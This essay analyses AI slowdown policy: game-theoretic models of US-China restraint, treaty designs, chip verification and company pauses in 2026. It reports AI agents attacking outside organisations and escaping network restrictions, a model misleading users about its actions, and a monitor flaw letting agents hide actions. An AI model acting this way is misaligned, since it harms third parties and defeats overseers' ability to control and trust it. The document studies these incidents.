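A government that decides to wait six years before launching superintelligence gains little if its rival launches in two. How long the human-level phase can last therefore depends on whether rival countries also hold back, and on how long each can trust the other to keep doing so.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but Carlsmith argues that it may be a stag hunt, as in one version of Grace's game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would have preferred to cooperate. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by copying the other, so cooperation can last without enforcement.

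In his example, there is a 50% risk of extinction if you rush to build superintelligence and your rival doesn't, and a 60% risk if the rival builds it first. If neither of you rushes, the risk is 10%. Suppose you value a surviving world led by your country at 1 and a shared world at m. If the rival holds back, you get 0.9m by holding back too and 0.5 by rushing, so restraint is your best reply when:

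0.9m > 0.5, which means m > 0.56 (roughly)

To fill in the rest of the game, suppose that a shared world is worth 0.7 to you, a world led by the rival is worth 0.2, and each country has an even chance of winning if both rush. Your average results are then:

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.08 | 0.63 |

This is a stag hunt, but holding back makes sense for a country only if it is at least 62% sure that its rival will too. Inspections can raise that confidence, even if nobody can punish cheating. Carlsmith warns that leaders can also lower it by insisting that the other side is bound to cheat, and so bring about the race they predict.

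With the same risks, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a shared world is worth only 0.5 to you. If both sides hold back, you get 0.45, which is better than a race but worse than rushing alone. So a government's willingness to share power can matter as much as its estimate of the danger.

Carlsmith's risk figures are also high. If a government thinks that rushing carries a 10% risk and waiting carries none, it should hold back only if it values a shared world at more than 0.9. Machine-learning researchers' median estimates of extinction risk are no higher than 10%, so a government that agrees with them will probably be tempted to rush.

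A government that doesn't believe in the extinction risk will rush no matter what its rival does. It may not even want an agreement that both sides would keep. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.84 to it, compared with 0.7 for a shared world. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance, racing is worth 0.6, so it would prefer an agreement even though it sees no risk of extinction. This suggests that the country in the lead will be harder to persuade than the one behind.

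### What one country's restraint does to the other

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The group argues that American restraint would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in America.

Gan includes this effect in a model of two countries from November 2026. The follower starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and by copying, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. Copying provides 81% of its progress at first. If the leader halts, there is less to copy as the gap narrows, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with steady research speeds:

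months to catch up ÷ months behind = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader halts. A six-month lead lasts 12 months if u is about 3.9, and six months if the follower copies nothing. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much copying they imply, so his model doesn't confirm that China would need a year.

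In the full model, halving the rate of copying gives the leader almost three more months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader a little over one. Better security against theft and distillation might therefore give the leader more time than restricting the follower's chips would, though Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost. The AI Futures Project says American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state. If they slowed down while improving their security, they might have a larger lead afterward.

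Slowing the follower doesn't always make the world safer, however. Gan calculates the risk of catastrophe from either country's systems if the leader adopts various rules and the follower keeps racing:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 47 points |
| Keeps its newest models out of research | 87% | 36 points |
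| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 31 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 10 points |

The risk cap and the older-models rule would make the leader's systems safer if it had no rival. But both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up. The follower would then have very dangerous systems, and it is assumed to learn about safety half as fast as the leader. The AI Futures Project likes these rules partly because they save time for that late stage. Gan's result suggests that the rules suit a country whose rival has agreed to similar limits, but could backfire for a country that acts alone.

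This is compatible with the group's claim about China. Gan's follower slows down when the leader does, but it still develops dangerous systems. His percentages also depend on the first country to reach top-expert-dominating AI somehow ending the danger from the other. If both countries reach that level anyway, the risk is 99% in a full-speed race and still 94% with the leader's 12-month pause. The choice of rule then matters much less than whether the follower also takes safety seriously.

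### Why the time to answer cheating runs out

If both countries pause for a year, the risk in Gan's model is 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A leader acting alone has to restart after 12 months or the follower will overtake it. A joint pause lowers the risk to 7% if it lasts two years and to 2.3% if it lasts three, still assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

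A pause gets harder to police the longer it lasts. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start would need 12 months to pass the leader's frozen systems. But both countries keep adding compute, so a follower that began cheating a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

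Gan then asks how long both countries would pay for enough inspection. He values a joint pause at 2.5 for each country, successful cheating at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while the other side races at 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the race resumes. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of detection, p, is high enough that:

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2, which means p ≥ 32%

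Inspectors need fewer resources to reach 32% in 12 months than in six. At the start of the pause, inspection lowers each country's payoff from cooperating by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing. After two years, inspection lowers it by 1.80, to 0.70, so both countries would rather race. Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when a country that cheated would need about 6.9 months to catch up.

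| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

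With inspection at half the cost, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it.

Inspections strong enough to deter a rational country from cheating may still miss one that cheats anyway. At 32% detection, such a country succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, while each gains only 1.5 from cooperating. A government that couldn't accept a 68% chance of being overtaken if its rival cheated would need far cheaper inspections than Gan assumes.

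Gan chose these values for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. With the 80% risk from his own race scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

The dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. But any pause that lets compute grow gives a country that cheats more compute to use. If neither country's research compute could grow, the follower would need the same time to catch up no matter how long the pause had lasted, and that time would be longer than the 12 months in Gan's example.

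### Two designs for an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the best-known proposal, Plan A, and presents it as a scenario that runs to 2040. Without the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause at top-expert-dominating AI in 2035 and restart in 2040.

Under the plan, training stops for a time after the deal while each country declares its chips. It then resumes in data centres that both sides can audit, under a shared ceiling on ability that they raise together. Companies publish their research but keep the finished models private. During the long pause, large numbers of expert-level AI systems work on safety. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the plan's creators put the chance of something like this happening at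 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping much sooner. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to be extremely dangerous.

| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
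|---|---|---|
| Where progress stops | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before AI can automate AI research |
| How long it stops | About five years, or longer if safety research needs it | Until the dangers are under control, possibly decades |
| Training | Allowed in audited data centres, under a rising ceiling | Banned above 10^24 operations and monitored above 10^22 |
| Research on better methods | Companies publish it | Governments ban work that leads towards superintelligence |
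| Oversight | Each country regulates its own companies and checks the other's | A council led by the United States and China |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much training compute as MIRI's proposed limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

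The ban on research exists because better methods would weaken this limit, as they would any compute threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the limit instead, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

The two groups disagree mainly about how long a treaty can last and whether more capable AI would help with safety. The AI Futures Project says a full stop would be better if the treaty were stable and more capable AI added little to safety research. But it expects even a well-run stop to collapse within a decade or so, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be uncontrollable or unable to make AI safe, so building them for that purpose is a gamble.

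MIRI says governments must stop AI development before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because afterwards they would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, so an agreement signed in 2027 might already be too late to avoid these more intrusive controls.

Plan A has a different weakness because it deliberately lets other countries catch up with the leader. In Gan's model, agreements between closely matched rivals are more fragile because each has less time to respond to cheating. If the two countries are equal and a secret head start must equal 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, cooperation can hold only until month 12.4, while Plan A's pause would last about 60 months. If six months of progress is enough, cooperation can't start at all.

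Two features of Plan A might make up for this. A country that cheated couldn't secretly use chips that foreign inspectors were watching, whereas the follower in Gan's model can use its growing compute freely. If the agreement collapsed, the plan also aims to destroy the compute added since the deal. Without that, Kokotajlo expects there might be 10 to 100 times as much compute as before the deal, which would make research three to ten times as fast by Gan's growth formula.

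China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that the chips could be destroyed without a war. If the deal broke down, each owner would be expected to destroy its chips before its rival could seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that one of the plan's authors thinks building so many data centres is worthwhile only if rapid growth is very useful and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable. If the destruction failed, the plan could lead to a faster race than the one it postponed.

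### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. A few firms also design and make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors at the factories could track each new chip to an approved data centre.

Finding the chips already in use would take customer records, electricity data and intelligence work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Satellite images provide an independent check on large sites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows, but they can't reveal what the chips inside are doing.

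Some inspections could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors count chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, provided governments let them in. Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think governments could introduce checks on chips' location, users and uses within about a year. They designed these checks for export controls but say the same checks could also support international agreements.

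It is harder to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. During training, racks of chips constantly exchange very large updates, while customers mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast connections between racks and limit the slower ones to hinder training. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters. But developers have methods that exchange updates less often, and nobody knows how well those would work for the most advanced models.

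Inspectors could also record the traffic and check a random sample. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network record what goes in and out, and isolated computers rerun part of the work to check that the results match. Even a tiny sample can catch large-scale cheating. If inspectors rerun one output in a million, and hiding a training run means disguising ten million outputs, the chance that they miss every disguised output is about 1 in 22,000.

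Checking a company's computations by rerunning them can expose its methods or its customers' data to a foreign government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the methods or data involved, but such proofs still require a great deal of computation for large models.

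Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment for Plan A to take one to two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a crisis came before the equipment was ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Preparing the equipment now would make a later agreement less disruptive, even for governments that never use it.

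Research is the hardest thing to verify, because a new method can be an idea in someone's head. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Plan A avoids some of this difficulty by having companies publish their work, but a secret project could also read what they publish.

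### Could a secret project outrun the agreement?

The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips and used them to develop military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's growth formula gives a similar result if the hidden project never gets more chips. With 1.5% of a leading company's compute, all of it used for research, the project would need about 15 years to make the progress that takes 18 months at full speed.

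If new chips doubled the hidden stock every six months, the same climb would take only about three and a half years. Keeping new chips out of secret projects therefore matters more than finding every old one. A country's hidden 1.5% would also be a larger share of one company's compute, which would shorten both estimates.

Better methods could shorten the time further. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed kept halving every eight months, a project with 10% of the leader's compute could match the leader's frozen systems in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half years. He expects slower progress than that during a pause. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was secretly building world-ending AI, but he is much less confident about pauses that last decades.

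Countries outside the agreement are another danger. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before another country caught up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, restricting chip sales to those that refuse, and escalating from sanctions to disrupting dangerous projects if necessary. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war, so the threat of disruption is much more credible against a small country than against China.

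### What arms control suggests

The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years, with a gap, until the last one expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018. A five-year pause falls within this range, but an agreement would need unusual luck to last several decades.

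Inspectors could check compliance with START by counting missiles, bombers and submarines, which take years to build. Each side also kept enough weapons to retaliate, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference. A hidden AI project might matter much more. In Gan's model, the time to respond could shrink even while the visible systems stayed the same.

Gan also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal secrets that threaten the inspected country's security. Gan's calculation counts only the resources that inspections use. If governments also feared giving away military or commercial secrets, they would agree to less inspection, and cooperation would end sooner than the dates he calculates.

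Kokotajlo points to some differences between AI and nuclear weapons that favour an AI agreement (reported in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Advanced AI could turn on its owners, which nuclear weapons are unlikely to do, and it could help a president take over his own country, which is hard to do with nuclear weapons. Each side therefore has reasons to restrain its own programme as well as its rival's.

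He thinks the closest precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. That cooperation depended on a common enemy and broke down soon after Germany's defeat. Fear of AI might have a similar effect, but only while both governments share it. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls for any high-level talks between the two countries to include AI safety, which is still far from accepting foreign inspectors.

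### Concentrated power and authoritarian rivals

An agreement strong enough to stop superintelligence could give someone too much power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or block new models without building any itself, as aviation regulators do with planes. Carlsmith worries that regulation and development would be harder to keep separate between countries, because there is no neutral authority above them. Countries might merge their work into a single project, or one might use overwhelming military strength to control the rest. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself.

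Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that decades of monitoring researchers would be safe. Plan A spreads power by letting several companies in several countries reach the same level while governments check each other. Carlsmith suggests independent oversight bodies and end dates that force governments to renew their powers. An end date would protect against abuse, but it would also give each country a regular chance to leave.

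The other worry is that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states. An agreement could in theory hold every country at its current level, but progress has to resume at some point, and somebody must judge whether the next system is safe. An international body would need to see the leader's methods to make that judgment, and Carlsmith expects some of the body's staff to pass them on to rival governments. Under Plan A, everyone would publish their research rather than try to keep their methods secret, so the United States would give up most of its advantage in methods. Carlsmith thinks national security officials would find that very hard to accept.

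Supporters of Plan A answer that China can probably steal much of this research anyway, so the United States would be giving up less than it seems. It would be giving up more, though, if American security against theft improved. Supporters also see the American lead as a reason to negotiate soon, because China would gain from an enforced tie while it is behind but would have less reason to accept one if it caught up.

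Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. He describes an alternative that Amodei proposed in 2024, in which democracies would build a clear lead, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting the democracies' terms. This protects the lead, but the democracies would have to build it quickly, and by Carlsmith's numbers rushing carries a 50% risk of extinction.

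## What companies can do by withholding, releasing or pausing

A company can slow down without waiting for a law or treaty, because it decides when to train a model, whether to sell access to it and whether to let people download it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and paused some of their training, which gives some evidence of how much delay such decisions produce.

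### What a release does to the pace

Releasing a model speeds up development mainly because the revenue helps pay for the next one. As Dean Ball pointed out, much of that revenue comes in the first few months on sale, so even a short delay is expensive. A release also helps rivals, who can distil the model and who learn what is possible. When OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek still released a comparable model about four months later.

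Amodei says his company, Anthropic, is pursuing a "Race to the Top", in which it tries to show that careful practices can succeed commercially, so that rivals feel pressure to copy them. In his November essay, he writes that this works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a good example also works from second place, as Amodei admits, so the benefit of staying first doesn't justify racing for it.

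If a company withholds a model, it gives up the revenue from that model, and rivals can't distil it. But the company can still use the model for its own research, so capabilities keep advancing. Withholding might even leave more chips for research, since the model isn't serving customers. Rivals may still learn what is possible. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, and once the proof was public, every rival knew that an AI system could do such work.

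Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is harder to undo than selling access, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this reason for postponing an open model in July 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI released its open models less than a month later.

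Open weights help followers more than leaders, because the best open models are some months behind the frontier. They can still speed up the leaders if outside researchers use them to find better methods, which any company can then adopt.

### How much did ChatGPT speed up AI?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. Microsoft soon agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google hurried to produce a competitor.

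ChatGPT's technology was not far ahead of what other companies had. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. ChatGPT ended both cases of voluntary restraint within four months, as both companies had opened chatbots to outside users by the end of March 2023. But the same facts suggest that somebody else would have discovered the demand for chatbots fairly soon, perhaps within a year.

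Investment took longer to increase. Together, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made roughly $150 billion of capital investments in each of 2022 and 2023, then about $230 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year since long before the launch.

Suppose ChatGPT brought the whole investment boom forward by a year. In the earlier example, compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so a later milestone arrives sooner by:

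12 months × log(4) ÷ log(12) ≈ 6.7 months

If the launch brought investment forward by only six months, the milestone would arrive about three months sooner. The effect would be larger if the extra chips also helped researchers find better methods, though it couldn't exceed the full year. It would be smaller if companies would have kept increasing training compute at the old rate anyway. An acceleration of a few months to a year seems plausible, but nobody can measure it, because the estimate depends on when a rival would have launched a similar product.

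### Spending a lead or leaving the race

A company that is ahead can slow down until its closest rival catches up, which people call "spending its lead". Suppose one company is a month ahead of its nearest rival and six months ahead of everyone else. If it stops improving its models, the frontier stops advancing for a month, until the rival overtakes it. If both leaders stop, the frontier stops advancing for six months. Either pause could last longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders.

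If the leading AI company is a month ahead, leaving the race for good would at first delay the frontier by about as much as waiting for its rivals to catch up. Its departure might then relieve some of the competitive pressure on the others, but they could also hire its researchers and take over its customers and chips. The company would also lose its access to frontier models, and so the chance to study their dangers or show that safer practices work. A company that waits for its rivals instead keeps its researchers, customers, chips and access to frontier models, and can use the extra month for safety research.

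Anthropic argued in June 2026 that if one company paused alone, it would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but it doesn't apply before a rival catches up, when the leader can slow the frontier on its own.

### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

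In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026 and, that July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

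His September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

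Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't cause one. Amodei thinks some of the coordination in the second step would need government help for legal reasons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

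Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Only Altman's reply included a new commitment, which concerned evaluators rather than speed.

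Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give society more time to adapt to each model, but the next phase could begin inside the companies almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The AI Futures Project's older-models rule does roughly the reverse, since it restricts the use of the newest models in research but lets companies sell them.

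In November, Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits, and Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's safety policy calls for tighter security and monitoring at that threshold, but not for slowing down.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

OpenAI did the most to restrain itself in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks, while Altman said it was slightly longer. OpenAI also suspended its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

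On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Later that month, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and permanently abandoned that agent's training run, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

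| What the company held back | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | About two weeks, before 18 August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no restart date | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown | Astra training and testing that met the new security rules |
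| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | ChatGPT and developers' access to existing models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled its October release; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December | Further training of the same base model |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | No plan to release it, as of August | Anthropic's development in general |
| Early training of a recent Anthropic model | Anthropic gave no length | Anthropic gave no details |

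OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model misled users about its actions more often than earlier models and did things without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep training the underlying model for later versions. OpenAI therefore kept most of what it had already invested, and its largest loss was probably in sales, because customers waited about two months longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

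How much Anthropic held back is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that after its own agents reached outside systems during security tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. It doesn't give the length of the pause.

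### Did anything slow down afterwards?

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. By Gan's formula, a complete pause of that length at the start of the takeoff period would delay OpenAI's final milestone by only about nine days, because the company would keep adding chips. The actual pauses were also incomplete, since much of OpenAI's research continued.

The new monitoring might delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If this applied to all its research compute, the same chips would do about 17% less research. Under Gan's formula, research would then be about 9% slower, which would add a month to an 18-month takeoff. The actual effect would be smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but it would last as long as the monitoring does.

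In August, OpenAI's managers gave no estimate of the delay, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Altman said the next model was still due soon but that the pause would affect later releases. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this, though the reason was the model's behaviour in tests.

Releases did not noticeably slow across the industry. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the day news of the cancellation came out, and OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months. Measured progress did not visibly slow either. METR found faster improvement than a year earlier in Anthropic models, including models that finished training as late as October. But METR measured only Anthropic, and no test of AI ability could detect a nine-day delay.

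The gap between public and private models may have grown instead. In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models were safe to release. Some wanted to stop training new ones, and others discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026).

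Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is right if the main danger is losing control of the model, since OpenAI's agents escaped during internal training and testing. Keeping a model internal does protect against criminals who would misuse a public one. But if both companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders could easily mistake this for a pause in frontier development.

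### Does competition defeat voluntary restraint?

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. OpenAI still stopped training twice and gave up a planned release, which shows that a company can hold back while its rivals continue.

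However, OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop training. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Another attack could have harmed the company more than losing a few weeks of training.

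A company has much less reason to stop for a danger that is years away or falls mostly on other people. None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether a company would stop for such a danger, because OpenAI could fix the security flaws it had found and resume quickly. Competition didn't prevent the pauses, but it may have kept them short. Google and Anthropic held back their chatbots for longer before 2023, but at that time nobody had shown how many people wanted one.

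### Whose interests does a slowdown serve?

Some critics suspect that calls to slow down benefit the companies making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. He argues that the industry shouldn't police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Within two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

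A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would suit the leader, and warnings about a product's power can attract investors. But OpenAI supported Amodei's call although it was behind in revenue, and cancelling a model costs money that investors care about. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time when Mills's report came out on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. One day's premarket trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that safety warnings reliably raise the share price.

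Amodei's motives also matter less if the limits are binding and apply to Anthropic too. He agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asks for legislation in his November essay.

A company might call a failed training run a safety pause, and this is harder to rule out. 刘 reports that readers of OpenAI's August announcement raised this possibility, and outsiders had no way to check. Evaluators inside the company could examine its training records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, have already found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. But Mowshowitz writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

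## What advocacy and public pressure have changed

Companies that are slow to keep such promises may move faster if voters, employees or politicians press them. Campaigners have tried to create that pressure since 2023. They could change public opinion, the political agenda, what laws and companies do, or when a capability arrives. The evidence is weaker for effects later in this list, because they have more possible causes.

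### What three appeals asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. Sam Altman objected that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought it asked for far too little. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender said it exaggerated AI's powers and neglected the harm AI was already doing.

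No major laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. No public model clearly beat GPT-4 before the six months were up, because building one took longer than that, so anyone looking only at releases could have thought the laboratories had complied.

Signers of the institute's October 2025 statement called for an open-ended "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, which published its own statement in 2023, counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, objected that the signers hadn't explained how a ban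 would work and that a ban would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on a goal can motivate people to work out the details.

Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law against superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Sanders's ban as permanent. A permanent ban would go further than the statement.

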